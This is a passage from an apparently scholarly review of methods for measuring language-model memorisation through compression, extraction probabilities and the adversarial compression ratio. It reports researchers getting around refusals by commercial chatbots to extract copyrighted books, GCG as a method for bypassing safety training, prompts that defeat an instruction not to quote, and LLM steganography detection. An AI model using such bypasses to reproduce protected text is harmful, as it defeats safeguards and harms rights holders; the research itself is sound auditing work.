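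Outputs that matched had a median perplexity of 1.079, or about 0.11 bits per DNA letter, while the others had a median of 1.008, or about 0.011 bits. Without a model, each of the four letters takes 2 bits, so both groups look extremely well stored by this measure, but the matches took about ten times as many bits per letter as the rest. Choosing outputs with higher perplexity therefore gave better results than choosing those with lower perplexity. This rule can only make sense among outputs that the model already predicts very well, because text it has learned nothing about also has high perplexity.

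Dividing by the compressed length removes most of these false positives but introduces false negatives. Suppose a web page prints a song's 32-token refrain eight times, and the model has stored it. Zlib encodes the refrain once and then refers back to it seven times, using about 1,200 bits in total. If the model needs 60 bits, the ratio is 0.05, more than three times that of the stored paragraph. If the model had not been trained on the refrain, it might need 140 bits for the first copy and 10 for the other seven together, a ratio of 0.125. Storage therefore reduces the code length by a factor of 2.5 here, compared with 18 for the paragraph. A cutoff of 0.03 would miss the stored refrain, and a cutoff of 0.15 would also flag refrains that the model was never trained on.

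Short secrets are also easy to miss. A ten-digit phone number contains at most 33 bits, so memorising it can shorten the code for the surrounding 256 tokens by only that much, about 3% for an ordinary paragraph. Scoring each text by the 50-token stretch with the shortest code helps somewhat. The choice of comparison also affects which texts turn up. In the GPT-2 experiment, comparisons with two smaller versions of GPT-2 turned up 13 and 10 random-looking strings, such as identifiers made of arbitrary digits, while the zlib ranking turned up only one.

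### Compressing whole books

A book gives a detector much more text to test than a 256-token passage. In *Llamazip*, Dréano, Molloy and Murphy (2025) built a working compressor from the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3. The compressor stores the first ten tokens of a file, then has the model predict each next token by greedy decoding. It counts consecutive correct predictions, and when one is wrong it records the count and the correct token. It then compresses this list with gzip. This is cruder than arithmetic coding, because the correct token is recorded in the same way whether the model ranked it second or thousandth. But if the model has memorised a book, the list of corrections is very short.

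In the table, the compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, so a higher number means a shorter code. Brotli is the best of the ordinary compressors in the comparison.

| Text | Brotli | Llamazip | Llamazip ÷ Brotli |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 3.23 | 40.32 | 12.5 |
| *Frankenstein* | 3.20 | 27.10 | 8.5 |
| Fan fiction posted after Llama 3's release | 3.43 | 3.77 | 1.1 |
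| Two academic books from 2024 | 3.56 and 3.60 | 3.95 each | 1.1 |
| Stories generated by Llama 3 | 4.99 | 6.68 | 1.3 |
| Stories generated by Mistral 7B | 4.69 | 6.60 | 1.4 |

*Alice* shrank from 148,479 bytes to 3,682, or 0.2 bits per character, while the three new texts took about 2. A general ability to predict English can't explain a difference that large, since the same model also compressed the fan fiction. The last two rows show a milder form of the first error. Language models tend to write predictable prose, so machine-written stories compress better than human ones even though they can't have been in the training data.

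Dréano and colleagues also propose a test that needs no outside compressor. They compressed each text with the model at its best settings and again at its worst, with weights rounded to 4 bits and only 16 earlier tokens visible instead of 2,048. The worst settings made the *Alice* file 12.5 times larger and the *Frankenstein* file 8.7 times larger, but the fan fiction only 1.2 times larger and the machine-written stories 1.5 and 1.6 times larger.

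They interpret this as the damaged model losing access to what it had memorised. That may be right, but the comparison changes two settings at once, and the 16-token window alone could explain much of the result. Many passages in a novel share their last 16 tokens with other text, and a model given only those tokens may be unable to identify the book.

The bigger limitation is the choice of books. *Alice* and *Frankenstein* are among the most widely copied novels in English, so we would expect a detector to work on them. The experiment doesn't show how often the detector would miss a book that appeared in the training data only once. Dréano and colleagues also can't confirm that Llama 3 trained on the two novels, because Meta has not published the training data.

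### Extraction probability as a number of bits

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books, including some obscure ones, on 14 models. They took passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, which they call the extraction probability. They repeated this every ten characters through each book. A single run of the model on each passage gives the exact probability, so they didn't need to generate any text.

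An extraction probability of p corresponds to a code length of −log₂ p bits for someone who has the model and the first 50 tokens.

| Extraction probability | Average attempts needed | Bits for the 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 100 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 |

A 50-token passage that the model produces half the time takes one bit to encode. Without a model, 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 would take about 750 bits. A passage can have a very short code even if the model rarely produces it. If the model gives every token a probability of 90%, it produces the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts, but the code is 7.6 bits long.

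Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which corresponds to a code of at most about 10 bits. They checked this threshold by running the same procedure on books from 2025, which the Llama models can't have trained on. Leaving aside the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most predictable of about 62,000 passages from the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, with at least 200 tokens of context, had a probability between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, or a code of 50 to 53 bits. The threshold is about 40 bits below that, so it should produce very few false positives on ordinary prose. It probably misses many stored passages, as the researchers acknowledge.

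A short code is good evidence that a model has memorised a passage, but it doesn't show that the model learned the words from the book being tested. As another control, the researchers tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It gave high probabilities, and therefore short codes, to a few passages, including quotations from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had probably memorised these words from other sources.

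The next table shows the percentage of a book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted passage, meaning a 50-token passage with a code no longer than the stated limit.

| Model and book | 6.6 bits | 3.3 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B, the same book | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, the same book | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
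| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

All three models trained on a collection that contained both books. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from that collection, so an average over many books would have hidden the result for *Harry Potter*. You can't add up the bits for separate passages to get a code length for the book, because the passages overlap and each calculation supplies 50 tokens of the true text without counting their bits. But the researchers also gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the first chapter and used a deterministic method to generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole book, which gives a much shorter description than the separate passages do.

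These conversions are affected by the researchers' choice to allow only the 40 most probable tokens at each step and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. This makes the code slightly shorter for a passage whose tokens are all among the 40. If any token is outside the 40, the passage has a probability of zero and an infinite code length, even if the model predicts the other 49 tokens perfectly. A probability of zero therefore doesn't mean that the model lacks a short description of the passage.

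### Near-copies

A model may also reproduce a passage with small changes, such as a missing comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to outputs within a few edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. In one example, Llama 1 13B continues a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly with a probability of 14.3%, or 2.8 bits. The slightly different version that greedy decoding produces has a probability of 14.8%, and a third version has 6.7%. The probability of producing one of the three is therefore 35.8%, or 1.5 bits.

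There are too many near-copies to check them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000, over 10¹² sequences differ from a 50-token passage in at most two places. The researchers therefore use beam search, which keeps the 20 or so most probable partial continuations at each step and drops the others. They add up the exact probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the original. Because the search can miss other near-copies, the total is a lower bound on the probability of generating one, and so gives an upper bound on the code length. Estimating a probability of 0.1% reliably by random sampling would take about 100,000 samples, while the beam search takes about as much computation as 20 samples.

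When near-copies were included, the share of Wikipedia passages that counted as extracted from OLMo 2 32B, an open model, rose from 1.42% to 2.57%. For some passages, the probability went from zero to over 85%. Restoring the exact text also requires specifying the corrections. By the count above, this takes about 40 bits for up to two replaced tokens, so the exact passage still has a description far shorter than 750 bits.

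### Commercial systems that don't return probabilities

All of these methods need the model's probabilities. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025 through interfaces that returned only text. They could not calculate a code length, so they asked each system to continue a book and measured how much of the book it reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. In response to plain requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%.

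Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 initially refused. After the researchers got around the refusals, Claude produced 95.8% of the book. GPT-4.1 produced 4.0% and refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure is weak evidence of how much of the book its weights contain. Most of the experiments with other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and the researchers don't claim that their results show the most each system could reproduce.

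An auditor who can't see the model's probabilities can estimate an extraction probability by repeating a request and counting the successes. This works for codes of one or two bits. A passage with a 10-bit code appears about once in a thousand attempts, and one with a 50-bit code about once in 10¹⁵, so the auditor can't distinguish the 50-bit passage from one the model would never produce.

### Do models memorise simple text more easily?

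In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) define a text's z-complexity as its zlib-compressed length divided by its original length. They prompted two open models, Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, with 32 tokens from a training text and counted the edits needed to turn the greedy continuation into the true next 64 tokens. Texts with lower z-complexity needed fewer edits on average, and fewer repetitions in the training data to reach the same number of edits.

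It seems reasonable that a text with less information takes fewer exposures to store. A model can also continue a simple pattern it has never seen, as GPT-2 did with number sequences, so a low number of edits can result from either memorisation or pattern continuation.

Duan and colleagues then looked at texts that had a z-complexity above 0.8 and appeared only once in training, since a model is less likely to continue these well by following a pattern. They tested the same texts on copies of each model saved at successive stages of training. The average number of edits showed no clear trend across these stages. For individual texts, the number rose and fell, and models later reproduced some texts they had failed to reproduce at an earlier stage, without having seen them again. Adding random noise to the weights could also make a model reproduce such texts. A completion test on the finished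 model can therefore miss stored text, and Duan and colleagues propose using the model's loss on the text to identify these cases.

The models may have seen these texts more than once. Two of the published examples are an automated help message from a chat channel and a product disclaimer, and text of this kind often circulates in slightly different versions. The researchers excluded a text if another training example shared a run of at least 30 tokens with it, but this would not detect a version with small changes every few words.

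In *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compressibility predicts how well a model reproduces a text. They gave open models 100 tokens from the models' training data and counted the edits needed to turn the greedy continuation into the true next 50 tokens. They call this count the memorisation score, although a higher score means less memorisation. Across 240,000 individual texts, OLMo 1B's scores had a correlation of only about 0.6 with either zlib compression or an entropy estimate, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

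They found a much closer relation when they grouped the continuations by the number of edits needed, from 0 to 50. For each group, they counted how often each token occurred and calculated the entropy of those frequencies, which is the average number of bits per token for a code that ignores word order. The correlation between a group's entropy and its number of edits was between 0.92 and 0.97 for the four models in their main results. For OLMo 2 7B, the fitted line rises from 3.7 bits per token for exact reproductions to 10.8 for complete failures. When they replaced entropy with the zlib rate of the combined texts, the relation disappeared, with a correlation of −0.26.

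The correlation across 51 sets describes averages. Individual texts still vary, so Huang and colleagues don't claim to predict the score of a single text. The relation also holds for text the model wasn't trained on. The correlation was 0.965 on questions from LiveBench, a benchmark released after OLMo 2's training data was collected. In one of these cases, the model continued a table of zeros with more zeros, and its output was only two edits away from the correct text. The correlation therefore shows that models reproduce low-entropy text more accurately, whether or not they have memorised it.

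The researchers try to separate the two cases by where the line starts, which was 2.2 bits for LiveBench and 3.7 for the training data. A rule based on this starting point correctly classified 8 of 10 datasets as training data or not. Both mistakes were on held-out texts of the same kind as the training data. For one mixed collection, the starting points were 6.2 bits for training texts and 6.3 for held-out ones, too close to tell them apart. The method may therefore detect differences in the type of text more than memorisation.

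*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) gives some evidence about which types of text models memorise. It tested whether models from six open families, given 32 tokens of context, produce the next 32 exactly. About 75% of the texts that the Pythia models reproduced were code, mathematics or other text with strict rules. Free prose made up 5.5% for the model with 1 billion weights and 8.6% for the one with 12 billion. In the newer OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models, the share of free prose was 45% to 48%, but the OLMo 2 figure is inflated because it counts a mixed category as prose.

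They also shortened the context to find the fewest tokens that still produced the same continuation. They divided this number by the original 32 tokens to get what they call the compression ratio. For the Pythia and StarCoder models, the ratio was often 0.5 or less, meaning 16 tokens or fewer were enough. It generally fell as models grew, although in several families it levelled off between 7 and 13 billion weights. This ratio differs from the adversarial compression ratio, which is higher for more strongly memorised text and comes from a search over all prompts. A low value may also mean that the continuation is easy to guess, a real possibility because so much of the text is code.

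### Text that takes unusually many bits

Conversely, hiding a message in an ordinary text adds information, so we might expect the text's code to be longer. *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (Shportko, 2026) argues that hiding a message P in a text without changing its meaning must raise the text's complexity by at least K(P), the Kolmogorov complexity of P, apart from a term that grows with the logarithm of the length. The paper uses a score based on perplexity to look for this increase in practice.

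He had a language model rewrite one to six sentences at a time so that each suggested one of eight colours, which hides 3 bits per sentence. Over 300 texts, the average score was 1.65 with the hidden message and 1.34 after another rewriting meant to remove it. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, but the score fell in only 63.3% of the pairs, so the score would be a poor test for a single text. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the message, since a language model's paraphrase may score lower simply because its wording is more typical of such models. The right baseline would be a similar rewriting with nothing hidden in it.

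The theorem gives the experiment little support. One step of the proof assumes that if a description of the meaning determines the text, then the text determines that description, which doesn't follow. Even if the theorem holds, it doesn't matter for a message of at most 18 bits, because the logarithmic term and the constants could easily be larger than that. A higher perplexity also raises only an upper bound on the complexity, which doesn't prove that the complexity itself has increased. Shportko notes that some sources allow perfectly secure ways to hide a message, which leave the probabilities of the texts unchanged. A detector that uses only code length would find nothing unusual in those texts.

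## How short a prompt can make a model reproduce a text?

A prompt can serve as a description of a text. If a model turns nine tokens into a fifty-token passage by greedy decoding, anyone with the model can restore the passage from those nine tokens. A prompt is also easier to show to a court than a code length, because a judge can watch the model produce the text from it. Schwarzschild and colleagues designed their measure of memorisation with copyright cases in mind. They argue that a model has memorised a text if it can output the text exactly from a prompt with "less information in it".

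### The adversarial compression ratio

Let y be a text and let x* be the shortest prompt from which the model M produces exactly y by greedy decoding. Writing |y| for the number of tokens in y, the adversarial compression ratio (ACR) is

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|.

Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of "To be or not to be, that is the question", which is 12 tokens long including its full stop. The four-token prompt "urgesTOBE quote!" produces it, so the ratio of text length to prompt length is at least 3. For another sentence, of 26 tokens, the shortest prompt they found had 45 tokens, a ratio of 0.58.

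A text counts as memorised if its ratio is above a threshold, τ. *Rethinking LLM memorization* (Schwarzschild, 2024) suggests several thresholds, including the compression ratio that gzip achieves on the text, the ratio from SMAZ, a compressor for short strings, and the ratio from a language model that certainly never trained on the text. In their experiments, the researchers set τ to 1, so a text counts as memorised if any shorter prompt reproduces it. Many fewer texts counted when they used SMAZ's ratio as the threshold. They leave the choice of threshold to regulators and courts, and say that the ratio would be one piece of evidence in a lawsuit but would not decide the case.

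They counted tokens instead of using code lengths because a token count is easier to explain to people without technical training and harder to manipulate. The owner of a model could flatten all its probabilities without changing which token is the most probable at each step. That would change the code length of every text but not the greedy output, and therefore not the ratio.

The definition has an exception. A chat model told to count from 1 to 1,000 outputs thousands of tokens from a very short prompt, although it doesn't need to store the list. The repeated "ab" string poses the same problem. Schwarzschild and colleagues call such cases a grey area and set them aside because they are mainly interested in creative works.

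### How MiniPrompt searches

There are too many prompts of even four tokens to try them all, so the researchers wrote a search procedure called MiniPrompt. It relies on greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for finding prompts that get around a model's safety training. GCG searches for a prompt of a fixed length that reduces the code length of the target text given that prompt.

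1. It starts with random tokens.
2. For each position in the prompt, it uses the model's gradients to list the replacement tokens that seem most likely to shorten the target's code.
3. It makes a batch of new prompts, each with one token swapped for one on these lists, and calculates the target's actual code length after each.
4. It keeps the best prompt of the batch and repeats from step 2, stopping early if the model now outputs the target exactly.

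MiniPrompt runs GCG at different prompt lengths, starting with five tokens and 200 steps. After a success it reduces the length by one token, and after a failure it increases the length by five tokens and the number of steps by 20%. It stops when the next length would be at or below one that has failed, or at or above one that has worked.

Under these rules, a result of four tokens for the line from *Hamlet* means the search must have succeeded with five tokens, then with four, and then failed with three. The next length would have been eight, which is longer than a prompt that had already worked, so the search ended. It tried three tokens only once and never tried two.

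An early failure causes a larger error. Suppose the first run, with five tokens, fails because of an unlucky random start. The search won't try five again, even if later runs succeed at ten tokens and all the way down to six. The measured ratio for a 12-token quotation is then at most 2, even if a four-token prompt exists.

For models with fewer than 7 billion weights, the search took a few minutes on one graphics card when a text had a very short prompt, and up to about ten hours when it needed a long one. Texts that the model has not memorised therefore take the longest to test.

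### What the 2024 experiments found

Most experiments used the Pythia models, whose training data is public. The texts were famous quotations, Wikipedia sentences from the training data, sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models were trained, and random sequences of 3 to 17 tokens. The table gives the results for the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights. The last two columns come from repeating the experiment with a cruder search, which picks replacement tokens at random instead of using gradients.

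| Text | Mean ratio | Share above 1 | Mean ratio, random search | Share above 1, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous quotations | 1.17 | 48% | 0.92 | 35% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 0.58 | 8% | 0.51 | 0% |
| Later news sentences | 0.40 | 0% | 0.42 | 0% |
| Random tokens | 0.21 | 0% | 0.00 | 0% |

We would expect this order from a measure of memorisation. Most of the Wikipedia sentences with ratios above 1 were formulaic ones that appear many times online, such as one saying that a certain building is a historic apartment building in Indianapolis.

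Larger models had higher ratios on the famous quotations. The mean rose from 0.63 for the model with 410 million weights to 1.56 for the one with 12 billion, and the share above 1 rose from 15% to 56%. Some of this increase probably occurred because a better model of English needs less prompting to produce any English sentence, whether or not it has stored that sentence. The mean for the later news sentences also rose, from 0.30 to 0.40, between the models with 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, and neither model can have seen those sentences.

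The researchers also had ChatGPT paraphrase the quotations. The mean ratio fell from 1.17 to 0.68 and the share above 1 fell to 11%, which they take as a sign that the test measures exact memorisation. But 11% is higher than the share for Wikipedia sentences from the training data, and few of the paraphrases can have appeared there word for word. The model may have used its memory of the original quotations to reproduce some of the paraphrases. If so, a ratio above 1 can indicate that the model stored a similar text.

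### Looking for text after unlearning

Unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model forget particular texts without retraining it from scratch. Schwarzschild and colleagues used the ratio to check three such methods.

The simplest way to try to stop a model from reproducing a text is to instruct it not to. When Llama-2-7B-chat was told to abstain from giving famous quotations, it refused to provide one, but MiniPrompt found a few extra tokens that made it give the quotation anyway. Over five quotations, the average ratio of quotation length to prompt length was 4.74 in one condition and 6.54 in the other, so the quotations were still easy to extract. These ratios appear to count only the added tokens and not the request for a famous quotation, which makes them higher than the definition would give.

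For the second test, they used TOFU, a collection of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. They trained Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on the whole collection, then trained it to give lower probabilities to 5% of the answers. After 16 steps of this second training, the model could not complete any of those answers exactly, but prompts shorter than the answers could still make it reproduce a considerable share of them.

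The third test used a version of Llama 2 that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. Of the Harry Potter texts tested, 57% had a ratio above 1 in the original model and 50% did in the altered one. The altered model also correctly answered questions about the books when the questions were in Russian.

These results show that a completion test can miss text that a model will still produce with a different prompt. Finding a short prompt can show that unlearning failed, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it worked. The tests would be stronger with a control. TOFU describes invented authors, so running the same search on Phi-1.5 before it was trained on the collection would show how often the answers have short prompts without any memorisation.

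### A low ratio doesn't show that the text is absent

MiniPrompt may not find the shortest prompt that exists, which is the one the definition uses. The length of the prompt it returns is therefore an upper bound on |x*|, and the measured ratio is a lower bound on the true one. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge this and ran the random search partly to check that their results did not depend on a peculiarity of GCG.

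The four kinds of text ranked in the same order under random search, but it missed some texts that GCG found. With the same model, 35% of the quotations scored above 1 with random search, compared with 48% with GCG. All of the Wikipedia sentences that GCG had identified fell below the threshold, so an auditor who had only the random search would have concluded that the model had memorised none of them. We don't know how many more texts a better search than GCG would find.

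A low ratio is even weaker evidence about the training data. *Obliviate* (2025) describes a method for stopping a model from reproducing chosen texts word for word while keeping its understanding of them, and points out that this may make tests such as the ACR less effective at proving that a developer used a text.

### Why the random-string check could hardly fail

Schwarzschild and colleagues cite the random strings and the news sentences as evidence that their method is "robust against false positives". For the random strings, we can calculate the probability of a false positive in advance.

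Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a random target of n tokens. There are 50,000ⁿ possible targets. The number of shorter prompts is

1 + 50,000 + 50,000² + … + 50,000ⁿ⁻¹,

which is less than 50,000ⁿ / 49,999. Under greedy decoding each prompt produces one output, so the shorter prompts can produce at most that many different targets. The chance that a random target is among them is therefore below 1 in 49,999, or about 1 in 50,000. For 100 random targets, the chance that even one has a shorter prompt is below 0.2%.

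The argument is the same as for coin flips, with tokens in place of bits. It applies to every model, whatever its training data, and to every search method, including one that tries all possible prompts. The check confirms that the software counts correctly, but it gives no information about ordinary sentences, which are far more predictable than random tokens.

### Counting bits instead of tokens

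Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. GCG prompts are usually gibberish, so each token can carry close to 15.6 bits. A token of ordinary English carries much less, because the earlier words make it partly predictable. A good language model might need about 4 bits per token for prose it has never seen, depending on the model and the text. The ratio counts prompt tokens and text tokens equally, although a prompt token may carry four times as much information.

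The next table applies this to a sentence of 20 tokens, or about 86 characters. For several methods that need no memory of the sentence, it shows how many bits the sentence takes, how many prompt tokens would hold that many bits, and the ratio for a prompt of that length.

| Way of writing the sentence | Bits | Equivalent prompt tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per character | 688 | 44.1 | 0.45 |
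| Gzip, at its rate for short English texts | 331 | 21.2 | 0.94 |
| 15.6 bits per token | 312 | 20 | 1 |
| A language model that never saw it, at 4 bits per token | 80 | 5.1 | 3.9 |

Reaching a ratio of 1 is therefore about as hard as compressing the text slightly better than gzip does. To compress a sentence better than a language model that has never seen it, a prompt would need a ratio above 3.9. Even the prompt for the line from *Hamlet* falls short of this, because its four tokens can hold 62 bits, while 12 tokens of unfamiliar English would take about 48. Pythia has surely memorised that line, but the prompt alone doesn't prove it.

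An unseen sentence could have a prompt shorter than itself. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁸ prompts of six tokens. If a model gives our 20-token sentence a code length of 80 bits, the sentence's probability is about 1 in 1.2 × 10²⁴. If the outputs of all these prompts were spread over possible texts in proportion to the model's probabilities, about 13,000 of the prompts would produce the sentence. The sentence would then have a ratio of at least 3.3 without any memorisation.

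Real outputs are spread less evenly. Under greedy decoding, many prompts lead to the same stock phrases, and some ordinary sentences may have no short prompt. The search is also inefficient. The mean ratio of 0.40 for news sentences suggests prompts about two and a half times as long as the text, far longer than the theoretical minimum.

So the threshold of 1 may work in practice because GCG is bad at finding short prompts for ordinary sentences. Schwarzschild and colleagues would probably accept part of this, since they say a compressor used to detect memorisation should not be good at compressing text in general. But the threshold then depends on the search method. A better method would miss fewer memorised texts, and could also find short prompts for texts the model has never seen.

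General knowledge of English is unlikely to explain a very high ratio of passage length to prompt length. If a five-token prompt reproduces a 100-token passage, the ratio is 20. The prompt holds 78 bits, whereas unseen prose of that length would need about 400. K(x | M), the length of the shortest description of the passage given the model, is therefore at most 78 bits plus a constant for the decoding software. Whether the model stored the passage depends on how many bits the passage would have needed if the model had not seen it.

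### A quotation from after the training cutoff

The news sentences were a real test because some could have had a ratio above 1, but none did. This is good evidence about news sentences, the Pythia models and this search, but Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that it is not evidence for the wider claim. The tests on Llama-2-7B-chat and Phi-1.5 had no controls, and neither news sentences nor random tokens resemble the famous quotations on which the main results depend.

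For a better match, they ran the procedure with Llama 2 13B on two quotes of similar length from athletes. One was the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". The other was a remark about worst-case scenarios that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training ended.

| Quotation | Tokens in text | Tokens in prompt | Ratio |
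|---|---|---|---|
| Gretzky | 17 | 14 | 1.21 |
| Brunson | 23 | 22 | 1.05 |

The threshold of 1 classes both as memorised. Cooper and colleagues don't doubt that the model memorised Gretzky's line, but they conclude that passing the test is not enough to show it.

This is a single example with a ratio barely above 1, and it doesn't strictly meet the original definition. The published code for MiniPrompt gives the model the correct text and checks that each next token is the most probable one, rather than generating output and comparing it with the target. In theory this is equivalent to greedy decoding, but the two calculations differ by tiny rounding errors. GCG stops at the first prompt that passes the check, often when the correct token is only just ahead, so a rounding error can change the output. In 11 of 16 runs by Cooper and colleagues, a prompt that the code had marked as successful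 did not produce the target.

They therefore changed the rule for success so that a prompt passed if the geometric mean of the target tokens' probabilities was at least 0.9. For Brunson's 23 tokens, the model then produces the whole remark at least 9% of the time when sampling tokens according to their probabilities. The description needs at most 3.5 bits beyond the prompt. This standard is reasonable, but a text can meet it without being the greedy output.

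The prompt for Brunson's remark also contains about ten of the remark's own words, including "allowed", "worst", "possible" and "scenario". Cooper and colleagues call this leakage and suggest penalising it by replacing |x*| in the ratio with |x*| + λo, where o is the number of target tokens that the prompt reuses and λ sets the size of the penalty. If o is 10, any λ above 0.1 would bring Brunson's ratio below 1. They have not tested how well the penalty works in general.

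Measuring compression already accounts for words copied into the prompt, because each one adds at least one token to the prompt's length. The prompt can still be shorter than the text because a good model, given the main words in roughly the right order, can fill in "to", "the" and "but" from its knowledge of English. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so 22 prompt tokens can hold about 330 bits, while an unseen remark of 23 tokens would take only 92 bits at 4 bits per token. With that much room in the prompt, a ratio slightly above 1 is unsurprising.

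### Setting the threshold with matched controls

Cooper and colleagues propose choosing the threshold by running the same test on texts that the model can't have trained on but that are otherwise as similar as possible. This comparison also deals with prompts that contain the text and ask the model to repeat it. When they gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct such prompts with Wikipedia passages, it succeeded for 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of later ones. Because the rates are nearly equal, success on this task is no evidence of memorisation, and the definition doesn't need a special rule against such prompts.

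To make the comparison precise, they calculate a score for each text, such as the probability that the model generates it. With N control texts, the p-value of a candidate text s is

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1).

Suppose an auditor has 99 controls and claims memorisation only when a candidate scores higher than all of them. If the candidate were another unseen text of the same kind, each of the 100 texts would be equally likely to have the highest score, so the auditor would make a false claim at most 1% of the time. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. It applies to one candidate at a time, so an auditor who tests a thousand candidates should expect some false claims.

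For MiniPrompt, the score could be the ratio, and the 99 controls might be pithy remarks made after the training cutoff. Testing them could take up to ten hours each, or about 40 days in total on a single machine, and a 0.1% error rate would need at least 999 controls. Finding suitable controls may be harder than paying for the computing. Some lines became famous because they were unusually neat, and new remarks may differ from them. A new remark may also quote something older. Cooper and colleagues note that there are no new Arthur Conan Doyle stories to serve as controls for the Sherlock Holmes stories, so an auditor would have to use other prose and disclose this.

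Their own large experiments use ordinary passages as prompts, which takes much less compute. They prompted OLMo 2 32B with 50 tokens from a Wikipedia article and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 10 tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54% of 5,000 passages from the training data and for 1.84% of 5,000 control passages from later articles, which is the false-positive rate. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only match among the controls was text that had been in the training data after all.

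They then allowed a false-positive rate of 0.1% and calculated the minimum probability a continuation needs to count as memorised. It was 0.95 for 10 tokens and 0.0000089 for 50. As code lengths, these thresholds are about 0.07 bits and 16.8 bits. Short texts are hard to classify because an unseen text may also have a very short code.

They matched each book with a later one by the same author, such as Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* (2003) with his *The Secret of Secrets* (2025). They then calculated extraction probabilities for Llama 3.1 70B throughout both books, as some of the same researchers had done in the study of 200 books. After removing quotations from older works, they took the highest probability in the later book and rounded it up to a power of ten to set the threshold. The thresholds for four pairs of books ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, or code lengths of 90 to 70 bits. The study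 of 200 books had used a threshold of about 10 bits.

With the new thresholds, passages that count as memorised cover 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. In the fourth book, Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, only one passage qualified. The thresholds come from the highest score in one other book, so they don't guarantee an error rate. But the results for the first three books don't depend on borderline cases. When the researchers required a probability 100,000 times higher, the shares were still 28.4%, 46.4% and 55.6%.

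Most of this text is too unlikely to appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing once. With 100,000 attempts per passage, the model would reproduce only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* at the same 95% reliability. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that exceeds the threshold and appears within a realistic number of attempts.

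### Counting how many prompts work

Dang and Mohaisen (2025), in *Memories Retrieved from Many Paths*, raise two other objections to the ACR. The computation it needs is hard to predict, because the search has to run GCG at many prompt lengths, and a threshold based on gzip doesn't account for how well a language model can compress text it hasn't memorised. They propose counting the different prompts that produce a text, on the theory that many prompts can produce a well-memorised one.

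The number of prompts required, P, depends on the text. For every i from 1 to |s| − 1, they give the model the first i tokens of a text s and calculate two things: the geometric mean probability of the remaining tokens, pᵢ, and the share of those tokens that the model's own continuation gets right, mᵢ. The memorisation score η is the average of

((|s| − i) / i) × pᵢ × mᵢ

over all i, and P is η × |s|, rounded up. They then run GCG from different random starts, up to 10 times or 2P times, whichever is more. The text counts as memorised if they find P prompts that differ enough in meaning, according to a separate model that compares sentences.

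This rule makes the test harder to pass for texts that the model predicts better. If the model completes a 20-token text perfectly from its first token, with every probability close to 1, then η is about 2.7 and the text needs 55 different prompts. A 20-token text with a score of 0.05 needs one. Dang and Mohaisen argue that a stronger internal signal justifies requiring more external evidence, but it would make more sense to require more evidence when the signal is weak. In practice, most texts in a varied sample needed five prompts or fewer.

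Dang and Mohaisen tested Pythia models of different sizes on 95 famous quotations. The share that counted as memorised rose from 20% for the smallest model to 84% for the one with 6.9 billion weights, and was 83% for the largest. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, GCG succeeded in 90% of runs on the memorised quotations and 10% of runs on the others. The two groups were bound to have different success rates, because Dang and Mohaisen had classified the quotations by whether GCG found enough prompts. They nevertheless present the gap as validation.

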